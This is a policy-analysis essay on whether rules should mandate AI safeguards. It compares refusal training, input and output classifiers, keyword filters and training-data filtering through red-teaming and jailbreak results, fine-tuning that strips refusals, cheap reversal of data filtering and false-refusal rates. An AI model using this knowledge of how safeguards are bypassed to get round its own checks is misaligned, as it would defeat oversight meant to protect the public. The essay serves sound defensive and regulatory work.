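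The standard and the tests of DeepSeek's models also cover different subjects. The tests included malware and phishing, while the standard's question bank doesn't have to include anything about cyberattacks. If the standard did shape DeepSeek's refusals, it probably had most effect on other topics.

There are also simpler explanations. DeepSeek may have spent less on safety, or it may have seen little point in hardening refusals in models that anyone can download and retrain. The drafters may even have written the test around what their companies already did. Results from one developer can't show that the standard caused the weakness. That would require comparing companies that had to meet the standard with similar companies that didn't, or comparing the same companies' models before and after they started preparing for it.

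### One technique, very different strength

As far as anyone can tell, all the models in CAISI's comparison had gone through some form of refusal training. Their developers used different data and different amounts of effort, and probably differed most in how hard they attacked their own models and trained them on the failures. A model that resists a common jailbreak 6% of the time would satisfy a rule that required only refusal training, just as one that resists it 92% of the time would.

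Refusal rates can also differ widely between models from the same company. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5% of requests in the company's jailbreak tests for cyberattacks, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier model. OpenAI credits new training techniques for the increase. Reliable refusal was important for Astra because it was the first model the company judged able to find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step.

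Some of that improvement may be an artifact of the test. The system card describes a fixed set of jailbreak prompts, covering cyberattacks, biology and violence, that OpenAI's automated attackers generated to defeat earlier GPT models. OpenAI says it expects those earlier models to score lower. If the 59% and 91.5% come from the same sort of prompts, only the older model faced attacks designed to defeat it.

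Half the prompts in each of OpenAI's fixed sets came from an attacker that the company had not used to produce training data, which makes it harder for a model to score well just by memorizing known attacks. A separate test used attackers that adjust to the model's answers over several turns. OpenAI kept these attackers out of training too, and Astra still did better than earlier models. Both tests ran on the model alone, without the classifiers and other protections in the version customers use, so they are better evidence about refusal training than most published figures.

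The multi-turn test gives the attacker a budget of *n* attempts, and the model succeeds only if it avoids giving unsafe help in all *n*. If a model does so in 91.5% of attempts, and the attempts are independent, it would survive ten attempts only about 41% of the time (0.915^10). Even a model that avoids giving unsafe help 99% of the time would have about a 63% chance of failing at least once in a hundred attempts. Real attempts aren't independent, since attackers learn from failure and a robust model may defeat a whole family of similar attempts. Still, a refusal rate means little unless one knows how many attempts the attacker gets.

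Refusals also don't improve steadily from one version to the next. In its December 2025 system card for GPT-5.2, OpenAI reported that the version that reasons at length resisted jailbreaks better than its predecessor, but the faster version resisted them less well than its predecessor. OpenAI attributed some of the faster version's errors to grading mistakes, but the rest seemed to be a real regression.

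The *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026), by the independent biosecurity group SecureBio, describes a test in which an AI agent has to get around the checks that DNA suppliers use to screen for dangerous orders. With the separate biological classifiers switched off, an early variant of GPT-6.2 Astra refused only 2.1% of requests. Earlier pre-release models had refused all of them under the same conditions. SecureBio sent OpenAI preliminary findings on October 30, and a week later OpenAI supplied an updated variant that refused 100%.

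In the early variant, the model sometimes replaced the dangerous sequence with a harmless one and kept helping, which was closer to a safe completion than to plain obedience. SecureBio acknowledges that this can reduce the direct risk, but points out that the help might still transfer to harmful material. This is a difficulty for the newer style of training, because someone has to judge how much a partial answer would help an attacker, whereas a tester can see at once that an outright refusal gave the user nothing.

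The variants with full production safeguards refused every request throughout, because system-level blocks caught what the model itself did not refuse, so customers would have had some protection anyway. SecureBio still considers the model's own refusals important, since an attacker might get past the classifiers and OpenAI may switch the classifiers off for trusted users.

*GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes OpenAI's summary of the system card, where the company says it saw regressions in jailbreak resistance and adjusted both models' refusal boundaries for high-risk requests. Moving the boundary gives a model a margin for error by making it refuse more kinds of request, but doesn't necessarily make it harder to manipulate. It can also deny legitimate users some answers.

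How often models refuse legitimate requests varies a good deal. Anthropic found that Sonnet 5 refused malicious requests in its coding tool much more reliably than Sonnet 4.6 but also refused more legitimate ones. A month later, in the card for Claude Opus 5, Anthropic reported high rates of harmless responses to single harmful requests and some of the lowest rates of false refusal among recent models. So a developer can sometimes keep both harmful responses and false refusals low.

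For Anthropic's strongest models, a single figure for refusal training would be hard to interpret. According to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026), Fable and Mythos are the same underlying model, but Fable has stronger safeguards for cybersecurity and biology, which make it suitable for general release. In the September card for the previous version, Fable 5.1, Anthropic reported no evidence of a critical-severity jailbreak. That result covers the model and its safeguards together, including classifiers with a deliberately wide safety margin, so it doesn't show how often the model would refuse without the classifiers.

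The variation in strength supports critics of technique mandates, because a developer can comply with a rule requiring refusal training and still ship a model like V4-Pro. But it also weakens the claim that refusal training is inherently fragile. If developers can make refusals much stronger with the same basic technique, a rule that names the technique doesn't by itself lock in the defense's current strength. Critics have to argue that the rule gives developers no reason to do the extra work, or discourages them from using something better.

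### Open-weight models

All of these results apply to attackers who can't modify the model. Someone who has downloaded the weights can remove the refusals by fine-tuning the model. Even GPT-6 Astra's improved refusals might not last long if its weights were public, although OpenAI's jailbreak tests don't cover this.

In *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety* (2023), Qi and colleagues found that fine-tuning can weaken a model's refusals even when nobody intends it. At the time, Meta was releasing the weights of its Llama models and OpenAI had begun to let customers fine-tune GPT-3.5 Turbo. The researchers argued that existing safeguards limited what a model did in use but didn't cover users who could retrain it. Fine-tuning on harmless, commonly used data reduced safety, though by less than fine-tuning on harmful data did.

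The later work on shallow alignment gives a likely explanation. If refusals depend mostly on the probabilities of a few opening tokens, even small changes from further training can disrupt them. A company that trains a model to answer customers' questions cheerfully also teaches it to start its answers with something other than a refusal.

This makes it hard to say who should be responsible for the result. Suppose a developer releases a model with good refusals, and a small firm fine-tunes it on its customer service records. The firm means no harm and may not know that the refusals have weakened. Testing only the original model would miss the weakness, and a rule that also covers the firm would have to require it to retest the model after fine-tuning.

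Developers also can't repair copies they have already released. When someone finds a jailbreak for a hosted model, the company can retrain the model or add another layer in front of it. Poireault (2026), in *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails*, reports that in July Anthropic added a classifier that blocked a known jailbreak in over 99% of cases. That jailbreak had prompted US export controls. DeepSeek could fix V4-Pro on its own service, but as Struppek and colleagues point out, the copies people have already downloaded will stay vulnerable.

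V4 is also capable enough that removing its refusals matters. In a 2026 evaluation, NIST put it about eight months behind the leading American models and called it the most capable Chinese model to date in the areas tested, which included cybersecurity and natural sciences. Removing the refusals leaves nearly all of that ability intact.

Refusal training still has some value in an open-weight model. Many people will use the model through a company that hosts it unchanged, and some people who try to misuse it will give up at the first refusal. If gpt-oss did as well as the other American models in CAISI's test, releasing weights doesn't force a developer to accept weak refusals. But a regulator worried about a determined group with some technical skill should assume that the group can remove the refusals, which is the main reason data filtering is attractive.

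## Classifiers that screen inputs and outputs

SecureBio's tests of GPT-6.2 Astra showed that outer safeguards can block requests that the model itself doesn't refuse. A developer can therefore run a fairly safe service with a model that has weak refusals, as long as those safeguards keep working and nobody can switch them off.

### How a developer builds a classifier

*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes how Anthropic builds such a classifier. The team starts with a *constitution*, here a plain-language list of permitted and forbidden kinds of content. For chemical weapons, the forbidden kinds include purifying restricted chemicals and scaling up their production, and the permitted kinds include explaining high-school chemistry and the properties of household chemicals. Without the permitted list, the classifier would block far more harmless questions.

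A language model with no refusal training then generates requests in every category, along with harmful and harmless answers. Other software translates these examples, rewords them, or recasts them in the style of known jailbreaks, and another model generates new attacks. The team adds ordinary harmless requests and fine-tunes a language model on all of it until the model can tell harmful text from harmless text. Because people write only the list and software generates most of the examples, the team can cover a new danger by adding it to the list and repeating the process.

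Classifying outputs is harder than classifying inputs, because chat services show an answer while the model is still writing it. After each token, the output classifier has to estimate the probability *p* that the full answer will be harmful. Training penalizes it at every token by −log *p* if the full answer is harmful and −log(1 − *p*) if it is harmless, which encourages it to recognize a harmful answer early. The service cuts the answer off when *p* passes a set threshold.

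A lower threshold catches more attacks but also blocks more legitimate users. A larger classifier makes fewer mistakes of both kinds but costs more to run. False alarms matter a lot because attackers are rare. Suppose that ten in a million conversations come from people who want help with a weapon, and that a classifier catches 95% of them while wrongly blocking 0.38% of everyone else. It stops nine or ten attackers and about 3,800 other people. A rule that required a classifier without specifying a threshold would let the company choose one, and the company loses customers through false alarms but may never find out about a missed attack.

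### The first red-teaming results

Sharma and colleagues invited 405 people to attack Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which was protected by prototype classifiers that screened for content about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. About 183 actively took part. They had to get answers to ten forbidden questions, for a reward of up to $15,000. The researchers told them how the system worked and, for most of the program, let them resubmit once after learning which answers had passed. They estimate the total effort at 4,720 hours, with a 90% confidence interval of 3,242 to 7,417, but warn that this may be too high because it relies partly on self-reported hours.

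An answer passed if it contained at least half as much relevant detail as an unguarded model's answer. None of the 113 reports passed on all ten questions, though nine passed on more than six. When the researchers required as much detail as the unguarded model gave, no report passed on more than five. One participant's apparent universal jailbreak was caused by a software fault that let up to 128 tokens through after the classifier had flagged the answer. An inspector who tested only the classifier would have missed that fault.

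The prototype also refused about 44% of ordinary traffic on Claude.ai, Anthropic's chat service, so no company could realistically have sold it. The paper's best-known result, that thousands of hours of attacks produced no universal jailbreak, applies to this prototype.

The researchers also ran a 10% sample of the participants' queries against several setups, for an unusually direct comparison with refusal training. Attacks succeeded only about 16% of the time against a model with no safeguards, probably because participants had often changed the questions so much that the answers no longer helped. Refusal training lowered the rate to about 14%. Adding an input classifier lowered it to 2%, and adding an output classifier as well lowered it to 0.5%. An improved version did even better on these queries while refusing about 1.74% of ordinary traffic, but the participants had no chance to attack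 it.

The figures Anthropic usually quotes come from another version, which covered only chemical weapons and was tested only against automated attacks. Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), a post about the same work, reports that jailbreaks succeeded 86% of the time against the model alone and 4.4% of the time with classifiers. The classifiers increased computation by 23.7%. The refusal rate rose by 0.38 percentage points, or about 19 of the 5,000 conversations sampled, which was too few to be statistically significant. Sharma and colleagues found the increase more noticeable for questions about chemistry.

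In February 2025, Anthropic invited the public to attack a demonstration system with eight questions about chemical weapons. According to Anthropic, 339 people spent about 3,700 hours on it. The system held for five days. Over the next two days, four participants got answers to all eight questions. One of them used a universal jailbreak, and another used one that Anthropic considered borderline universal. HackerOne, which ran the challenge with Anthropic, reports in *How Anthropic’s Jailbreak Challenge Put AI Safety Defenses to the Test* that the prizes totaled $55,000.

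The challenge was easier than a real attack in two ways. An automatic grader told participants whether an answer was detailed enough, which someone building a weapon would have to find out in a laboratory. Anthropic also left the classifiers unchanged all week, but in normal operation it could have updated them after the first success. However, a state weapons program could spend far more than these participants did.

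Willison (2025), a programmer who writes about language models, objected to the focus on universal jailbreaks because a jailbreak that worked on only some of the questions would also reveal worrying gaps. Sharma and colleagues argue that a non-expert needs reliable, detailed help with nearly every step of a long process. Their most successful participant got fully detailed answers to six of the ten questions across all reports combined. If an attacker has a 60% chance of getting each answer, and a weapon takes ten independent steps, the chance of getting all ten is about 0.6% (0.6^10). The researchers use a somewhat more generous version of this model, which they call illustrative. This is reassuring about novices, but much less so about an expert who already knows nine of the steps.

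### The 2026 successor

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes a weakness in the first design, whose output classifier processed only the answer. Some answers look harmless unless they are read with the request, so the team built an *exchange classifier* that processes both together.

In new red-teaming, the researchers counted an attack as a high-risk vulnerability if, on more than five of eight questions, it got answers at least half as detailed as an unguarded model's. Attackers found 13 such vulnerabilities in the first design in 695,000 attempts, and two in the exchange classifier in 226,000. Four attacks on the first design worked on all eight questions and took an average of 27 hours to find, while the only one that did so on the exchange classifier took 100 hours.

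The exchange classifier used 50% more computing power than the first design. To reduce this, the researchers put a less demanding classifier in front of it to screen all traffic and pass on only what looks suspicious. A false alarm at this first stage uses some extra computing power but doesn't block the user, so the researchers could make it very sensitive.

In the final version, the first stage is a *linear probe*, which is much simpler than a language model. As the main model processes text, it produces long lists of numbers called *activations*. The probe multiplies each activation by a learned weight, adds up the results and converts the total into a probability: *p* = σ(*w*·*a* + *b*), where *a* stands for the activations, *w* for the weights and *b* for a constant, and σ turns any number into one between 0 and 1. The main model already computes the activations, so the probe adds almost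 no computation. When the probe passes an exchange on, the system decides using a weighted average of the probe's score and a full classifier's score. This works better than averaging two ordinary classifiers, apparently because the probe and the classifier tend to make different mistakes.

Cunningham and colleagues compare the four designs as follows.

| Design | Computing cost (first design = 100) | High-risk vulnerabilities per 1,000 attempts | Ordinary traffic refused |
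|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 100 | 0.019 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150 | 0.009 | 0.038% |
| Two-stage exchange classifier | 27.8 | 0.009 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then probe and classifier together | 3.5 | 0.005 | 0.050% |

The clearest improvement is that the classifiers now need less compute. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports that they add roughly 1% to the compute used by Claude Opus 4. The same post reports an 87% drop in refusals of harmless requests, from 0.38% to 0.05%. But the first design, when rebuilt for this comparison, refused only 0.073%, so most of the drop must have come from something other than the new architecture, such as better tuning or a different sample of traffic.

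The evidence that the final design is also more robust is weaker. In about 1,736 hours and 198,000 attempts, red-teamers found one high-risk vulnerability and no universal jailbreak. At the first design's rate, they would have found about 3.7 vulnerabilities on average, but they would still have had about a 12% chance of finding one or none. The result also depends on who is attacking. Participants in the bounty program found no universal jailbreak for the two-stage exchange classifier either, but experts outside the program did, using automated tools and substantial effort.

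Attacks that get past a classifier often make the model less useful to the attacker. When Cunningham and colleagues applied two attacks of the kind that had worked against the first design, Claude Opus 4's accuracy on difficult science questions fell from 74.2% to 32.3% with one and 49% with the other. The loss varies a lot, though, and the researchers expect attackers to find methods that weaken the model less.

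### Biology and cybersecurity

Hardly anyone has an innocent reason to ask how to produce a nerve agent in bulk, but in biology and cybersecurity, legitimate work can look the same as preparation for an attack. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) gives the example of live vaccines, which require scientists to grow the pathogen they want to protect people against.

Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 in June 2026 with almost all biology questions blocked. *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (Anthropic, 2026), the launch announcement, says flagged requests went to a weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8, so a false alarm usually meant a worse answer rather than a refusal. Requests were rerouted in fewer than 5% of sessions, across all subjects the classifiers covered. That figure isn't directly comparable with the 0.05% refusal rate of six months earlier, but it is probably higher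 mostly because Anthropic had decided to block more.

By August, Anthropic had rewritten the biology constitution with expert advice and retrained the classifier. In its tests, this cut biology requests sent to the weaker model by about 85%. Requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design still went there, so Fable 5 remained unsuitable for professional biology research. Cunningham and colleagues note that OpenAI also uses a two-stage system, whose first stage checks only whether the content relates to biology.

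For cybersecurity, Anthropic sorts requests into four categories. The classifiers should block uses that mainly benefit attackers, such as writing ransomware, and allow plainly benign ones, such as debugging. Two categories fall in between. The classifiers partly block the low-risk one as a safety margin, and should block the high-risk one entirely for now. The high-risk category includes penetration testing, in which an organization hires someone to break into its systems and find the weaknesses. That work differs from a crime mainly in who does it and with whose permission, which a classifier can't reliably judge from the text. Better training can't fully solve this problem, so Anthropic gives vetted users separate access.

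The right boundary also depends on what other models can do. Anthropic is willing to let Fable 5 find vulnerabilities that other widely available models can find, but wants to stop it from finding those they can't. A competitor's release could therefore suddenly make a boundary too strict. Anthropic also gave Claude Sonnet 5 lighter cyber safeguards than its strongest models because Sonnet 5 was less capable. A regulator that fixed one boundary for every model would be too strict with some and too lenient with others.

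Before launch, Anthropic ran a cyber bounty program that found no universal jailbreak in over 1,000 hours. Fable 5 complied with none of the single requests for help with cyberattacks that one outside partner sent, including some that used 30 publicly known jailbreak techniques. But the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, made progress towards a universal jailbreak during brief testing.

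### Replacing a classifier

A developer can replace a classifier without changing the main model's weights, which avoids the risk that retraining the model to refuse will weaken it elsewhere. The developer can also run a new classifier on real traffic without letting it block anything, to see how many false alarms it would cause. Anthropic did this with its probe-based system for a month from December 2025. The probe is less portable than an ordinary classifier because it reads the activations of one particular model, so a new model would need a new probe.

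The jailbreak that led to US export controls in June 2026 shows how quickly a developer can train a replacement classifier. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), Amazon researchers bypassed the model's safeguards and had Fable 5 identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, write code showing how to exploit one. Anthropic found that weaker models could do the same. The government imposed the controls on June 12, three days after launch, and Anthropic suspended access for everyone. By June 30, the company had trained a classifier that blocked nearly all uses of the technique, and the government had lifted the controls.

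The new classifier also flagged more harmless requests during routine coding. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1, released two months later, reports fewer false alarms than Fable 5 had at launch, even though Anthropic still used a wide safety margin. A patch can therefore start out crude and improve later, but until it does, legitimate users have more of their harmless requests flagged.

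### Whether classifiers are as fragile as refusals

In the most direct comparison, about 14% of attacks succeeded against refusal training alone and 0.5% against refusal training with both classifiers. Participants had designed those attacks to defeat the whole system, so the classifiers weren't tested only on older attacks aimed at refusals. The prototype's very high refusal rate helped the classifiers in this comparison, but the improved version did even better with far fewer refusals.

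Attack times support the same conclusion. The attacks on DeepSeek-V4-Pro took between 15 minutes and two and a half hours, while the universal jailbreaks against Anthropic's first design took 27 hours on average. The comparison is rough because the testers, questions and success criteria all differed, but the gap is large enough to reject the claim that the best classifiers are as fragile as the weakest refusals.

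The evidence doesn't show that classifiers in general are strong. Nearly all of these figures come from Anthropic and describe its own product, and people have bypassed several versions of it. Anthropic reports that government testers at CAISI agreed that both the old and new cyber safeguards were extremely strong, which is useful evidence, but its post doesn't give their measurements. The term "classifier" also covers a small model trained on a few hundred obvious examples, which could be a much weaker defense.

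### Keyword libraries and the word "filtering"

The Chinese standard also lists a tool older than classifiers, the keyword library. This is a list of words and phrases, and the simplest filter blocks any text that contains one of them. The filter needs little computing power, so it runs on almost any device, and an inspector can see exactly what it blocks. But it ignores context. If the list contains the name of a toxin, the filter stops a doctor asking about treatment and lets through a poisoner who avoids the name. Adding words catches more attacks but also blocks more legitimate questions. A learned classifier can use the rest of the sentence, and an exchange classifier can use the rest of the conversation.

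The weekly library updates that the Standardization Administration of China expects are easy to make and to check. A new entry takes effect at once but covers only that word or phrase. Retraining a classifier takes longer, but the new version may also recognize related requests that nobody listed.

The standard's appendix of reference methods also says that a keyword library has to cover at least 17 of the 31 listed risks, while classification models should cover all of them. Neither provision sets a level of robustness. Struppek and colleagues attacked V4-Pro through DeepSeek's official service. If DeepSeek runs the required input screening there, it didn't stop them, though it may have been looking for political content instead.

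"Filtering" can mean matching a user's request against a list of words, running an exchange classifier on every answer, or, as the standard uses the word, removing material before training. These methods act at different times and fail in different ways. If a law required developers to "filter" dangerous content without specifying how, a company could comply by matching requests against a list of words.

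### Open-weight models

Anyone who downloads an open-weight model can leave out the classifier without fine-tuning or special skill. They can also leave out the linear probe because, although it uses the model's activations, it is a separate calculation.

Anthropic's Fable and Mythos are the same underlying model, but Fable has extra classifiers. These classifiers are separate from the model's weights, so they would offer no protection if someone stole or published the weights.

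A requirement for classifiers could still help when a company hosts an open-weight model for customers, because the company controls the whole service. The requirement would have to apply to the host as well as the developer. The output-review module that the Chinese standard requires for models on a user's own device probably works well enough on an ordinary phone, but someone who has the model's files and controls the computer could run the model without the module.

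### Whether a 2023 rule would have delayed classifiers

A regulator writing a rule in 2023 could have included classifiers, because they already existed. Sharma and colleagues cite several from that year, including Llama Guard, which screens both inputs and outputs. Evidence that a classifier could hold off skilled attackers for a long time without blocking too many ordinary users came later. Critics of technique mandates could argue that a 2023 rule would have required refusal training and missed classifiers. This is true of a rule that mentioned only refusals, since a developer could have complied without screening any inputs or outputs.

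It is harder to judge whether the rule would also have delayed that work. Sharma and colleagues did it as part of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, a voluntary commitment under which the company may release a model with dangerous abilities only if its safeguards reduce the risk to an acceptable level. A rule that set refusal training as a minimum wouldn't have removed that incentive. By May 2025, less than four months after the paper, Anthropic was inviting outsiders to test the classifiers on Claude Opus 4, according to Anthropic's *Testing our safety defenses with a new bug bounty program* (2025). A company without a similar commitment might have treated refusal training as enough, but we can't tell from Anthropic's history how common that would have been.

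A detailed rule about classifiers could also have become outdated quickly. Suppose that in early 2025 a regulator had copied Anthropic's published design and required separate input and output classifiers. Within a year, Anthropic had a version that read requests and answers together and cost about 3.5% as much to run. Under that rule, a developer who wanted to use the newer design would have had to persuade an official that a single classifier counted as both. A rule that required developers to screen inputs and outputs by any effective means would have allowed the change.

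## Removing dangerous material from training data

Someone who downloads an open-weight model can leave out its classifiers and fine-tune away its refusals. They can't switch off data filtering in the same way, because the model never learned the dangerous material. This makes filtering the obvious candidate for a mandate on open-weight models. Experiments so far mostly support filtering for biology, but they also show that it is surprisingly easy to undo. The result for hacking, which comes from the largest model, is much weaker.

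### How filtering works

Each training document shifts a model's weights slightly toward predicting similar text, so the model learns a lot about a subject that comes up in thousands of documents. Refusal training leaves that knowledge in place, so an attacker only has to change how the model answers. If developers filter the subject out of the training data, the attacker has to teach it to the model, which takes more training and requires suitable texts.

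Training data can run to hundreds of millions of documents, so developers usually start with a screen that needs little computing power and look closely only at the documents it flags. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) built a filter of this kind for biology in *Deep Ignorance*. They had a language model list the key terms in 24,453 documents on subjects related to biological weapons. About 92% of the training documents contained fewer than two of those terms, and the filter kept these without further review. A small classifier then checked the rest and removed those it labeled as dangerous biology, while keeping ordinary material such as a textbook chapter on cells. The classifier used less than 1% of the computing power needed to train the model.

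In the strictest version, the researchers skipped the classifier and removed every document the keyword list flagged. That was 8.4% of the documents in the main phase of training and 9.4% in a shorter final phase. Keyword lists are a poor way to screen users' requests because they ignore context. Their false alarms do less harm in training data, where each one removes a single document from a huge collection rather than turning away a customer.

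### What the filtered models could still do

O'Brien and colleagues examined whether knowledge filtered out of a model's training data would stay missing once someone had the weights. They trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch, each on 550 billion tokens of text. The models differed only in the filtering and any later safeguards. The researchers then tested them on harmless questions that serve as a proxy for knowledge about biological weapons.

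Always picking the longest answer scores 46% on the standard multiple-choice version of this test, while random guessing would score 25%. So the researchers dropped questions that other models could answer from the choices alone, and added a format in which the model never sees the choices side by side. In that format, the filtered models did about as well as chance. On the multiple-choice questions, filtering lowered scores less than *circuit breaking*, which scrambles a trained model's internal processing of harmful material. The researchers saw no loss on tests of common sense, reading comprehension and 53 school and professional subjects outside the filtered area.

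The main result O'Brien and colleagues report is that filtering held up more than ten times as well as the safeguards they had added after training. They fine-tuned the models on 305 million tokens of text related to biological threats, over 10,000 training steps. Earlier safeguards had typically failed within a few hundred steps. Fine-tuning on Wikipedia text quickly undid circuit breaking, but it didn't bring back the dangerous knowledge that filtering had kept out. A small firm that adapts a filtered model to its own records is therefore unlikely to restore that knowledge by accident, whereas it might accidentally undo a model's refusals.

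Filtering did not stop the models from using information that someone gave them. The researchers wrote 1,000 questions based on biology abstracts and asked each one with and without its abstract. Filtered models answered well when given the abstract. Circuit breaking helped prevent this, so the two safeguards complement each other, but no combination of them withstood an attacker who both fine-tuned the model and supplied the text. The researchers point out that a person who can find the right paper could read it themselves, which limits how much the model adds. This is reassuring when one document contains the answer, but less so when the hard part is combining many documents.

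The same weakness could be useful on a hosted service. A company could train one filtered model and give vetted scientists a version connected to a restricted library, without training a second model.

The experiment was limited to small models that weren't trained as chatbots, and it tested them on factual questions rather than on helping with laboratory work. Filtering also seems to work better against some harms than others. When other teams removed toxic text from training data, the resulting models were sometimes easier to attack. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that filtering works on precise facts that come from few documents, but not on general tendencies such as rudeness or willingness to help with a harmful request.

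### Anthropic's experiment and the tests of 2026

The same month, Anthropic reported a smaller effect in *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering* (Chen, Tucker and colleagues, 2025). The researchers removed text about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons and trained a medium-sized model on what remained. Accuracy on multiple-choice questions about those subjects fell from 33.7% to 30.8%.

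Anthropic describes this as a 33% reduction because it measures from the 25% that guessing would score. The unfiltered model scored 8.7 points above chance and the filtered one 5.8. Both descriptions are fair, but the unfiltered model scored so close to chance that the test couldn't show a large effect. The researchers found no significant loss in general knowledge, prose or code. They left fine-tuning attacks to future work, so the experiment doesn't confirm the *Deep Ignorance* results on those attacks, which matter most for open-weight models.

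The study shows how easily a sensible-looking filter can go wrong. The team compared six ways of recognizing dangerous text. A large model with written instructions did best on their test documents but was too expensive to run on everything. When they used it as a second check after a smaller classifier, the model trained on the filtered data did slightly better on the weapons questions than one trained without filtering. The researchers suggest that real training documents differ too much from the artificial ones they used to compare the methods.

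Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, tested whether filtering gets weaker as models grow. They removed medical content, as a harmless substitute for dangerous material, from the training data of models with 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters. They then measured the *compute slowdown*, which is how many times as much computing power it takes to train a filtered model to do as well on medical text as an unfiltered one. The slowdown grew with model size. For the largest models, it was about 30 times when the filter removed whole documents and more than 7,000 times when it removed individual tokens.

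Token filtering lets the developer keep the rest of a useful document. If an article about indoor farming contains one sentence on food poisoning, the developer can remove only that sentence. For the same loss of medical ability, token filtering reduced biology ability less than document filtering did, though it still reduced it slightly.

A filtered model may still answer questions on a subject it hasn't learned. One of Rathi and Radford's filtered models answered that bone cysts are a type of bacteria. A developer would probably want such a model to decline, and token filtering made this easier to teach. Models trained with the tokens hidden refused medical questions about twice as often as the unfiltered model, but models trained on filtered documents refused ordinary questions almost as often as medical ones. The Chinese standard, which requires filtering of all training data, also limits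 false refusals to 5% in its reference test, so a crude filter might make that test harder to pass.

The evidence on resistance to fine-tuning is less favorable. In the largest models, undoing token filtering took 13 times as much text as undoing an unlearning method applied after training, but undoing document filtering took only 1.5 times as much. O'Brien and colleagues also filtered whole documents and found a far bigger advantage over the alternatives they tested. The subject may explain the difference, since medicine is much broader than the biology of weapons, but the unlearning methods also differed.

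Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) report the most discouraging figures in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*. Their models work with protein sequences instead of sentences and can predict, for example, how a mutation will affect a protein. Such models help researchers develop medicines, but could also help someone design a dangerous virus. The team, which included members of the UK AI Security Institute, removed viral proteins from the training data and trained models with up to 3 billion parameters.

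Filtering again had more effect on larger models. As the models grew from the smallest size to the largest, the filtered ones gained only 36% as much skill at predicting viral mutations as the unfiltered ones, but 99% as much for other proteins. The researchers then restored performance almost completely by fine-tuning the models on the missing proteins, which cost no more than about $80 in computing time.

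Maiwald and colleagues also estimate that someone with suitable text could reverse the filter in *Deep Ignorance* for less than $100. O'Brien and colleagues had conceded that 10,000 steps is not many, since anyone able to run a hundred can run thousands. They expected getting the text to be the main obstacle. The research dataset they used and its test questions had cost over $200,000 to make, and they guessed that an attacker might have to spend tens of thousands of dollars and find expert help. Protein sequences, by contrast, are mostly public.

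So how long filtering works depends on how scarce the missing material is. Even if it is scarce, one capable group could obtain it, retrain the model and share the result for everyone else to download. Filtering an open-weight model's training data therefore protects against people working alone, and probably delays the rest. In the protein experiments, undoing the filtering did take more resources for larger models, and Maiwald and colleagues think this could become a serious obstacle for much larger ones, though nobody has shown this yet.

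### Kimi K3.1 Pro and hacking

The Chinese developer Moonshot AI published a comparison on a model more than 400 times the size of those in *Deep Ignorance*. The model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, has roughly 3 trillion parameters and was released with open weights in October 2026. Baptista (2026) reports in *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* that Moonshot removed cyber-related material from the training text and reinforcement learning tasks but kept general programming. The company said it didn't want its open weights to push the limits of cyber capability.

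*Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) reports that a version trained without the cuts solved 90.5% of the tasks on Moonshot's own test of exploiting real software flaws, while the released model solved 81%. The previous model, Kimi K3, had solved 33.3%.

Without filtering, the score would have risen by 57.2 points in one generation. Filtering reduced that gain by 9.5 points, or about a sixth, but the released model still solves more than twice as many of these tasks as its predecessor. This would have counted as a success under a rule that required developers to filter and involved checking only that they had done so.

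The cuts doubled the share of tasks the model failed, from 9.5% to 19%. A harder test might have shown a wider gap, because the model trained without the cuts solved 90.5% of the tasks, which is close to the maximum.

Unlike the other experiments, this one started from a model that had already been trained. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes Kimi K3.1 Pro as a version of K3 with much more training on top. Maier's *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (2026) reports that Moonshot traced the growing skill to security material in the middle stage of training and to security tasks in the reinforcement learning, and removed data from both. Whatever K3 had learned from its original training text presumably stayed. Filtering from the start might have done more, but would have meant training a 3-trillion-parameter model again.

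Filtering might not have done much more, because hacking is hard to separate from programming. Repairing a flaw and exploiting it both require reading the code, working out what it does and noticing where it fails. Maier reports that nobody set out to teach the model to hack, and that the ability came from broad training on code. Moonshot could probably have lowered the score further by removing more of that code, but coding is K3.1 Pro's main selling point, and Moonshot reports that it scores within a point of Claude Opus 5.5 on one coding test. The difficulty of filtering out hacking fits the suspicion that filtering works best on precise facts, such as the details of an obscure laboratory procedure, which a model can't easily infer from other material. A model can infer a good deal about breaking software from knowing how to build it.

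The data filtering may also have to provide most of the protection. The Decoder reports that when the British and American AI institutes tested K3, its safeguards blocked neither exploit development nor offensive operations. If K3.1 Pro is similar, it has little protection beyond the filtering, and users could remove any other safeguards anyway.

Moonshot's restraint is also limited by what other developers release. Moonshot reports that DeepSeek's V4.1-Flash, a rival open-weight model, scored 85.7% on the same test, so anyone who finds K3.1 Pro too weak can download that model instead. This is one of the better arguments for a mandate, since filtering one model achieves little if a comparable model is unfiltered. The rule would have to cover developers in several countries to make much difference.

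### Filtering as a requirement

Rathi and Radford note that most leading developers already do some basic filtering for safety, and the makers of two prominent biology models left out many viral sequences. A mandate would therefore mainly affect developers who do none, though it could also improve the others' filtering if it included quality requirements. Anthropic's failed second check suggests that a developer could run an impressive-looking filter in good faith and get no benefit from it.

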